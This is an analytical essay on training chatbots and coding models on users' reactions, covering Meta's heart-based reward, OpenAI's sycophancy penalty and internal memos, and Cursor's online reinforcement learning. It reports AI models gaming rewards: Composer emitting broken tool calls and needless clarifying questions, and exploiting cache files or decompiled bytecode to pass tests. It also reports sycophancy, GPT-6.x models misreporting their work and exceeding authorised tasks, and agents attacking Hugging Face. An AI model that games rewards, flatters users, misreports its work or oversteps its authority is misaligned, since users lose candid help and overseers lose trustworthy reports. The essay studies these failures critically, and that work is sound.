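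People often leave a heart to end a conversation. In the training data, responses containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average response. This may have been because goodbyes appeared when satisfied users were about to leave, rather than because the goodbyes themselves pleased them. The reward model learned the association, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye.

The share of responses with "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. The goodbyes were most obvious when a prompt was unclear. In one conversation with the aggressive version, the user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye after every message. Han and colleagues list visible reward hacking only for this version, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself like this. But most of the rise in goodbyes had already appeared in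 the moderate version, and both versions ended with a follow-up question only about half as often as the baseline.

Goodbyes can explain little of the gain in hearts. In the training data, natural goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate. Even if unprompted goodbyes did the same, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would increase the heart rate by about 2%, while the observed increase was 28%. The rest must come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

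The habit also shows how much depends on the choice of signal. Meta's heart reactions encouraged farewells, whereas Chai's rule, in the work by Irvine and colleagues, would have discouraged them because it labelled the last replies of every conversation as bad. Neither company had set out to prolong or end conversations for users' benefit.

Han and colleagues note that premature goodbyes may please users in the short term and reduce engagement later. A company therefore has a commercial reason to find and remove them, but less reason to remove warmth that people like, even where a plainer answer would have served them better.

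### Helpfulness, safety and facts

Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave every comparison between responses unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The gap between scores is more informative. The helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so if the published scores are on that scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is just under 52%.

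Hearts may not have caused all of this loss, because a larger weight on hearts also left less training for the other goals. Helpfulness had 70% of the total weight in the baseline, 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one. Han and colleagues generally found that heart and helpfulness scores rose together, which makes the reduced training on helpfulness a more plausible cause than the pursuit of hearts itself. They could have tested this by stopping a copy of the baseline after 77% of its training, when it would have had as much training on helpfulness and safety as the aggressive version, but none on hearts.

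Optimizing for hearts tended to conflict with safety because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores to correct refusals. Using a small safety classifier to filter such cases out of its training data helped only marginally. Han and colleagues left most of the data as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one. The increase didn't grow with the weight on hearts, and Han and colleagues don't report the number of test prompts, so part of it could be noise. Still, the introduction's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" overstates the aggressive version's results. Elsewhere they call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable and recommend the moderate version as the better balance.

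The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The team read responses that had received hearts and found that many were factual answers that users seemed to believe were correct. Users can reward only apparent accuracy, and the reward model had to predict from the text what they would believe. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

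This conclusion is much narrower than their original argument that users should replace raters as the standard. Han and colleagues treat the fall in helpfulness as a real loss and use it to decide how far to pursue hearts, so in practice they trust users on warmth and raters on substance. That division is sensible, and a later Meta team kept trained annotators as its main source of reward in *CharacterFlywheel*. But if raters are a poor guide to what users need, a lower score from a model trained on raters' judgments isn't necessarily a loss, and the extra hearts might show that the new versions were better. Settling whether users or raters were right about the aggressive version would take a measure that depends on neither, such as checking its answers for errors.

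### Replacing one signal with many

Han and colleagues suggest trying other signals, including retention and trust. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did something similar with Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the team work. Instead of predicting a single reaction, their model makes 39 predictions about the user's behaviour, such as whether the user will gain an insight, agree, complain, write long messages or return within several days. Some predictions cover the same behaviour over different periods. A developer can give each prediction a positive or negative weight.

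The researchers compared different weightings of signals on simulated users, with a separate model predicting who would return. Optimizing directly for retention raised predicted retention less than half as much as optimizing for a mixture of 26 signals, because a single reply barely changes the prediction of whether a user will return days later. Rewarding long messages led users to dwell on their problems and increased signs of distress. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the mixture's gain in predicted retention, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about themselves when responses were chosen for this kind of signal.

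The agreement result further weakens the case for hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who leave them tend to return. If a chatbot can bring people back almost as well by getting them to agree with it, a signal can be linked to retention without tracking good answers.

Zhu and colleagues report that a model trained on the mixture improved retention among real users and several signs of useful therapeutic conversation. This is a developer's account of its own product, and they compared weightings only in simulations. The mixture also did not prevent reward hacking. When they used it as the reward in reinforcement learning, the chatbot's average response grew from 116 words to 253, and the extra words added little. This had not happened when they used the mixture only to choose among finished responses.

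## OpenAI's use of user signals after the rollback

Meta's researchers could see what got worse at each weight on user approval before recommending one. OpenAI has published no such comparison, so outsiders have to judge its use of feedback after April 2025 from its promises, system cards and leaked memos. In posts on 29 April and 2 May 2025, it promised to test models for sycophancy, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when users like the model, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 that August. The other two promises are harder to check, and by October the company was under pressure to get more people to return each day.

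### Sycophancy as a penalty

OpenAI had dealt with the model's flattery in April 2025 by changing the system prompt and restoring an older model. For GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025, it changed the training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's training and safety tests, the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use. It then used the score as a reward signal, so that flattery lowered the model's reward.

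OpenAI then measured sycophancy in two ways. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out sycophantic responses. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, compared with 0.052 for the fast GPT-5 model that answers most questions and 0.040 for the slower reasoning model. The live test used a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Among free users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, and among paying users it was 75% less common.

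The live result is more reassuring than the offline one because the offline messages resembled the conversations used in training, and a model can improve on familiar material without changing much elsewhere. Nobody had selected the live conversations to provoke flattery, yet flattery fell by slightly more than the 64% measured offline. But OpenAI calls the live figures preliminary and gives only relative changes. For example, if GPT-4o flattered people in 10% of its responses, GPT-5 would still do so in about 3%.

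OpenAI also doesn't state in the card whether it used the same scoring method in training and in the live test. If it did, any flattery the method failed to recognise would go undetected in both.

The example from the April section shows how much this could matter. With a weight of 0.3 on users' reactions, a candid answer earned 0.48 and a flattering one 0.55. Suppose there are two kinds of flattering answer, one blatant and one subtle, which both earn 0.55, and that the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three. The developer now subtracts 0.2 times a sycophancy score from the reward. With $\beta = 0.05$ as before, training gives these shares:

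| Answer | Sycophancy score | Reward after penalty | Share without penalty | Share with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0 | 0.48 | 11.0% | 43.6% |
| Subtle flattery | 0.3 | 0.49 | 44.5% | 53.2% |
| Blatant flattery | 1 | 0.35 | 44.5% | 3.2% |

The average sycophancy score falls by 67%, from 0.58 to 0.19, which is close to what OpenAI measured in live use. The penalty makes candid answers four times as common, but it also makes subtle flattery more common, and more than half of all answers still flatter the user. A company that saw only the average score couldn't tell this outcome from one in which every kind of flattery had fallen by two thirds.

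Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and that an MIT lab found it much improved in simulated crises. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. These tests concern people in distress, so they don't measure whether the model overpraises users in other situations, such as when they share a business plan.

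### A router trained on users' choices

The same system card discloses that OpenAI used behavioural signals in a new way, to train a router. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system of several models, and the router chose which one answered each message. OpenAI trained it continuously on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct.

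A router doesn't write answers, so it can't learn a new way to flatter users. It affects only which of the available answers a user gets, like Chai's best-of-N sampling. If people preferred the fast model's replies to personal questions because they were warmer, a router trained on preferences would send more of those questions to it. Training the router on measured correctness as well can counteract this for mathematics problems, but much less for questions about a marriage.

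### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) three days before it released GPT-5. The company said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. OpenAI also planned to change ChatGPT so that it would help users think through decisions such as whether to leave a partner, instead of deciding for them.

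OpenAI has given up time spent as a goal, which removes the incentive that worried XiaoIce's developers. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful. That assumption had already failed once, with HH, the version OpenAI had to withdraw, and simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that agreement alone can bring people back. Monthly returns might be a better guide if people tire of flattery, but nobody has shown that they do.

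OpenAI said only two things about ratings in the post: that it had "changed how we use feedback" and that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. This could mean that the company stopped using thumbs ratings as a reward, gave them less weight, or kept them and added the sycophancy penalty. Training with a smaller weight would still favour whatever pleases users, only less strongly. If OpenAI kept the reward and added the penalty, training would favour responses that please users and don't look like flattery to the scorer. OpenAI confirms the penalty in the GPT-5 card but doesn't say whether it also kept the thumbs reward.

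Long-term usefulness would also be hard to measure. Someone who asks for advice on a business plan can rate the answer at once, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good. By then the company will have replaced the model several times, and many other things will have affected the business. Return visits are attractive partly because the company can measure them soon enough to use the results.

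OpenAI's argument for trusting itself with these choices is commercial. If ChatGPT really helps people, they will want to keep subscribing, so OpenAI describes its goals as "aligned with yours". This argument works best where customers can tell whether they were helped, because someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot has improved their judgement will renew just as readily as someone whose judgement did improve.

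Advertising weakens the argument further. A subscriber pays the same however many messages they send, but in a product funded by ads, each extra message is another chance to show an ad. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* notes that Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "sort of uniquely unsettling", and cites a report that OpenAI was testing several kinds of ads by late 2025. A product team that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to prefer the candidate model that produces them, even if no model is trained on ad revenue.

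### Users who missed GPT-4o

GPT-5 scored lower on sycophancy, but some users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out. It restored GPT-4o for paying users within days of the complaints, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Some people who missed GPT-4o may have missed its warmth rather than its flattery. A chatbot can be affectionate and still tell someone that a plan won't work. But a reward that penalises sycophancy may also suppress warmth if the two usually occur together in the training conversations, much as Meta's reward model treated goodbyes as a sign of satisfaction. If so, some of the complaints were about this side effect. Others probably came from people who liked being agreed with. OpenAI's published scores can't separate the two groups because they measure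 only how sycophantic the answers were.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the update reduced responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also introduced new tests, described in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions or mania. These tests were a step forward, since OpenAI had said in August that it was still learning to measure emotional dependency, but the company was again evaluating its own model.

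In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax its restrictions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users could now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as candid, quirky or friendly, and adults would later be allowed erotic conversations. A personality setting lets people choose a warmer chatbot without changing the model for everyone else, whereas training on thumbs-up ratings changes it for all users. But the setting offers less protection to people harmed by a chatbot's warmth, since they may well choose the friendly option.

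### Code Orange

That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent an urgent announcement to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley declared a "Code Orange", wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

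OpenAI's public description of its aims is milder. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, spoke of "healthy engagement" and repeated that the company watches return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. The two accounts are compatible, since daily active users are the people who came back or arrived that day. But staff who have to raise return visits by December have less reason to ask why they rose than they would if OpenAI only watched them.

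The target didn't require any new users. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it three days a week (an invented figure). About 343 million people would use it on an average day. That number would rise by 5% if each user opened it 3.15 days a week instead, or about one extra day every seven weeks. Five successive updates that each raised daily use by 1% would be enough, and a change in tone that small could easily go unnoticed.

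This pressure can work through A/B tests alone, even if user ratings aren't part of the reward. A sycophancy limit would block another model that flattered as blatantly as HH. But among the candidates that passed, a team trying to meet the target would still favour the one that brought the most people back.

### Code red

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in another internal memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing unnamed people, reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including AI agents and advertising. The Wall Street Journal obtained the memo and, according to Gizmodo, reported that Altman wanted ChatGPT to answer faster and more reliably, handle a wider range of questions, and offer more personalisation.

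Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* quotes the Journal as reporting that Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals" and that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena".

OpenAI's executives publicly confirmed the general push, but not this instruction. Turley wrote on X that the company wanted to make ChatGPT "feel even more intuitive and personal", and TechRadar's *Sam Altman declares a ‘code red’ for ChatGPT as Gemini usage surges* quotes him as naming capability, growth and wider access as the focus. A week after the memo, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said on stage that a big part of the effort was faster improvement "in focus areas within the models" (Fortune, 2025).

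Tangermann takes the memo to mean that OpenAI would rely on users instead of human professionals, even if its models became more sycophantic. The quoted words don't establish this, since "better use" could also mean filtering out unreliable ratings, or counting approval only when an answer is correct. But the LM Arena goal makes these harmless interpretations less likely, because a model can rise in that ranking only by giving answers that visitors prefer. According to the Journal, GPT-4o had already done well there after heavy training on users' choices between side-by-side answers.

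The push for personalisation matters as much as the phrase about signals. Memory was one of the three changes that OpenAI suspected in April, and the models trained by Williams and colleagues used background information to pick out the few users who rewarded harmful encouragement. A company that made its chatbot more personal and trained it more heavily on user approval would combine the two conditions of that experiment. The memos show what OpenAI's leaders wanted by the end of 2025, but they don't prove that the company did this, and the only evidence for the most relevant instruction is still one newspaper's account of the memo.

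### A launch that OpenAI blocked

OpenAI had promised to let four kinds of behaviour problem block a launch: hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It publicly acted on deception in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI confirmed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

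The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was costly, and it shows that OpenAI will stop a model because of how it behaves. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop one for flattering users. OpenAI had tightened its rules after July, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and a model that exceeds its authority while using tools is dangerous in a way that an overfriendly one isn't. OpenAI also stopped Astra based on internal tests, whereas HH was difficult to stop because real users had tried it and liked it. OpenAI's promise will be hardest to keep when return rates are good and the only objection is that the model feels off.

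The release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November suggests that the bar is a matter of degree. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Jain had said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in two areas, one of which was how it reported its work to the user. The omissions may have been rarer or less serious this time, but OpenAI still launched the models after finding and disclosing a decline in honesty towards users.

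### Sycophancy in the GPT-6 documents

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship before GPT-6.2, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends, at much greater length than the GPT-5 card did. But its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring have no separate heading for sycophancy. The alignment tests are mostly about how models behave as agents, such as whether they respect a refused permission or attack a system outside their task. The appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna repeats these tests.

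Two groups of tests are closely related to the subject. In the first, a simulated user tries to draw the model into a bad response over a long conversation, and OpenAI measures the share of the model's messages that comply with company policies. This method is better than asking single questions, because dependence develops over many messages. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. In the second group, which tests for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty.

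Neither result replaces a sycophancy score. A model can praise a weak essay without making the writer dependent on it, and can report its own actions truthfully while agreeing with a user's mistake. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether GPT-6 Astra flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did. A plausible reason for the change of emphasis is that an agent that breaks into other computers is a more urgent problem. But OpenAI can clearly measure flattery in ordinary use. It did so for GPT-5, and in the card for the later GPT-5.5, it estimates how often disallowed content appears in a sample resembling real traffic.

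### How feedback enters training now

The Astra card's section on training mentions varied datasets and reinforcement learning for reasoning, but not user feedback. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to summarise their training data on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI trained the model on data from its other services, but not on interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself, which had not yet been released. OpenAI says it may use people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs.

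This confirms that users' conversations can reach the training data, but it doesn't show what the company does with users' reactions. The form has one box for three possible uses of a conversation: as text for the model to predict, as a prompt for reinforcement learning, or as a source of ratings for a reward model to learn from. Only the last of these trains the model to seek approval.

Earlier feedback can also affect a new model indirectly. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. If one of them had learned a habit from users' ratings, its answers could pass the habit on to Astra, even if OpenAI had stopped using ratings by then. That would be hard to detect from a list of the new model's rewards.

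OpenAI's opt-out doesn't cover conversations that users rate, so to keep a conversation out of training, a user has to opt out and also not rate it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both describe what the company may do with a rated conversation, but not how much weight a rating has in the reward.

The GPT-6 card describes a use of feedback that avoids most of the problem. OpenAI collected conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new model answer again. It then checked whether the new answer contained any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. User complaints determine which conversations are included, but answers are scored on factual accuracy, so a model gains nothing by pleasing users. Because people flag only the errors they notice, the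 test misses false answers that users believed, like many of those that earned hearts at Meta.

OpenAI reports another measure for its newest models that doesn't depend on users' approval. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites LifeVal, the company's own test of difficult everyday tasks, on which GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Such a test comes closer than a thumbs-up to measuring whether people got the help they wanted. But it still scores only the immediate answer, whereas OpenAI's promise of 29 April 2025 was about long-term satisfaction.

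## Models retrained on live use, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much users' ratings count in its training. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, has explained in more detail how it trains on users' reactions, and its training cycle is much shorter. By September 2025, it needed about two hours to release an update to one model and collect the reactions for the next update. By March 2026, it could release a new version of a much larger model every five hours. Meta retrained its social chatbots only every three to six weeks, but it published test results for each version.

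### A reward for showing nothing

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to offer nothing.

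One solution is to filter suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, cites a finding that GitHub's Copilot assistant did this in 2022 by scoring each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and skipping the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the Tab model itself, using reinforcement learning with a reward based on which suggestions users accept.

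In Jain's example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns 0.15 on average. At 10% it loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

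The threshold is a product decision. A reward of $1-c$ for an accepted suggestion and $-c$ for a rejected one sets the threshold at $c$. With $c = 0.25$, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. Jain offers these values only as an illustration. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

### Why the data has to be fresh

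Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ (a particular suggestion, or none) when the user's code is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward. The slope of the average reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a) \;=\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)$$

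because the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own actions. Cursor can estimate it by recording what the model suggested, checking whether the user accepted it, and averaging the products. It needs no theory of how programmers react and no separate reward model.

The estimate is correct only if the actions come from the version that Cursor is updating. Suppose the current version offers suggestions A and B equally often. Users accept A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.15 and 0.35, and training should make B more common. A single weight sets the probability of A, and the slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B, as in the first section's example. The table gives the estimate from the current version's data and from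 the data of an older version that offered A 90% of the time.

| Source of the data | Estimated slope | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.15 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.35 = -0.05$ | A becomes less common |
| Older version | $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.15 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.35 = +0.05$ | A becomes more common |

The old data pushes the model towards the worse suggestion, because A appears so often that its small rewards add up to more than B's large ones. Developers can correct this by weighting each old example by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Each B would then count five times and each A just over half. This gives the right answer on average, but the result can depend on a handful of examples. Cursor avoids most of the problem by releasing each new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collecting fresh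 data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$). The benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before (an invented figure), they would now see 790, accept 303 and reject 487 instead of 700.

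GitHub achieved something similar for Copilot without using acceptance as a reward. GitHub says a large reasoning model grades each of Copilot's next edit suggestions against written criteria, and the grade is the reward. Staff revise the criteria as they find new kinds of unhelpful edits. GitHub uses developers' reactions later, in A/B tests to decide which candidate to release. The November 2025 version showed 24.5% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 26.5% higher rate and hid them 25.6% less often.

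A model could therefore become less intrusive without being trained on live reactions. The two companies started from different models, so the figures don't show which method works better. GitHub's method was slow, though. The company tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer, and none was good enough to replace the version from May.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A programmer describes a task, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it on live use:

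1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their responses into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the update.
3. It runs the new checkpoint on fixed tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

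The cycle takes about five hours. Like the Tab loop, it keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add that old data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. Even with fresh data, the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample size, margin of error or starting rates. The largest improvement was in latency, which a model can reduce by working more efficiently or by doing less. The reward comes from users' responses, so the edit and follow-up measures aren't an independent check on it.

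Most of Composer's training happens outside live use. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the next version's ability to continued pretraining and to reinforcement learning on tasks that closely match real use. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live use can't replace this training because people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the computing infrastructure, called live training "the cherry on top".

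Simulation also gives a clearer signal. A developer can repeat a simulated task (Dzhulgakov mentions 16 or 128 attempts) and compare the attempts, whereas a live user provides only one. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with users keeping 90% of the edits, and half are hard, with users keeping 30%. From live data alone, a kept edit looks equally good on either kind of task, even though it is much more likely on an easy one. In this example, the mixture of tasks makes the variance of the signal 60% larger than it would be if every attempt could be compared with others at the same task.

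Cursor still trains on live use because programmers are harder to simulate than their computers. Cassano also reports that models sometimes recognise a simulated environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in live training. Both resemble Tab's option of showing nothing, but Cursor didn't intend them.

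The first problem involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. When a model usually fails at a task, training makes its genuine attempts less likely. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls became more likely because they were never penalised, even though they were never rewarded either. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

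In the second case, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. As a hypothetical example, an edit might earn 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. The model would then earn the most by asking whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit, even if the request was clear. If a question earned −0.2 instead, the threshold would fall to 40%.

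Some of these questions would have been useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped sharply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but did not publish the new formula.

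A reward based on thumbs ratings, by contrast, would discourage clarifying questions, because Meta's users often left such questions unrated.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores data. But they argue that live training also makes hacks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they need working code, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" for the training system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it produces a better model by definition.

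That last step is circular. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward didn't reflect what users wanted. Users who got a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so the model was never trained on their annoyance. Cursor writes that it found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate, but it doesn't say how it discovered the broken calls.

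Cheating in a simulation can also be detected. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which an AI agent deletes a feature from working software and the model is rewarded for passing tests after rebuilding it. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found and diagnosed both cases with the help of agent-based monitoring tools, which could inspect how the model had reached its result even though there was no user to complain about it.

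The claim holds best for failures that users notice and that Cursor's reward counts. If Composer repeatedly breaks a build, programmers will undo its edits or send angry messages, and no designer has to anticipate that particular failure. Simulations lack this feedback, though it gives no protection against code that only looks right.

Suppose half of a model's edits work, 40% fail visibly and 10% fail silently. Users keep the working edits and the silent failures, which earn 1, and reject the visible failures, which earn 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula from the first section gives these shares after training:

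| Outcome of the edit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 50% | 76% |
| It fails, and the user rejects it | 40% | 8% |
| It fails, and the user keeps it | 10% | 15% |

Users now keep 92% of the edits instead of 60%, and much of this is real progress. But silent failures have become 50% more common, and no measure based on users' immediate reactions would reveal the increase. The example assumes that working edits and silent failures are equally easy to learn. On tasks that are too hard for the model, silent failures would be easier to learn, and training would favour them more. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, and people then accepted more of its faulty programs.

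### Failures that users keep

birdwatcher (2026), a blog, quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article by the chief executive of Carrington Labs, which makes risk models for lenders. He reports that newer models such as GPT-5 often write code that appears to run successfully but doesn't work as intended, because the model has removed safety checks or produced fake output in the right format. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't establish that training on users' reactions caused the problem.

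Programmers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. The developers estimated that Cursor made them 20% more productive, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. The study was small and used tools from early 2025. Better models may have removed the slowdown since then, but developers wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing one.

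Whether an edit stays in the codebase is an imperfect sign of its quality. Thoughtworks' *Complacency with AI-generated code* (2025) cites GitClear research which found that duplicate code increased in 2024 while refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) declined. A duplicated function that nobody removes counts as a kept edit, so if programmers clean up less, more edits are kept even if they are no better.

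The costs may also appear too late to affect the reward. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Live users complain more readily than simulated ones, but they can't report a problem they haven't found yet. *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2026) describes technical debt, the future work that quick or poor solutions create, as an invisible risk that can suddenly cripple a large organisation. By the time a defect surfaces a month later, Cursor could have released over 140 newer checkpoints. Its engineers could still trace the defect to an edit and use it in training, but only if they had kept the record and looked for such cases.

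### Meta's fifteen versions

The characters in Meta's AI Studio are social chatbots that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model from Llama 3.1, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the goal was engagement, which Meta measured by breadth (the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active) and depth (the average amount of activity among users who were active at all).

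For each new version, Meta sampled recent conversations from users and internal testers. Trained annotators compared responses and picked the more engaging one, and Meta trained the main reward model on these choices. It then trained the language model with supervised fine-tuning, a small round of training on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning. Finally, Meta compared the new version with the current one for seven days, usually giving each to 10% of users.

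In CharacterFlywheel, users' behaviour affected the weights mostly indirectly. Their conversations supplied training prompts, and predictions of their reactions helped select fine-tuning examples instead of serving as direct rewards. (The paper's description of the method also mentions these predictions as auxiliary rewards, so its account isn't fully consistent.) A/B tests then showed which versions and training methods worked. The main reward came from annotators who judged what was engaging, so CharacterFlywheel is a weaker case of training on user reactions than Composer or Meta's experiment with hearts.

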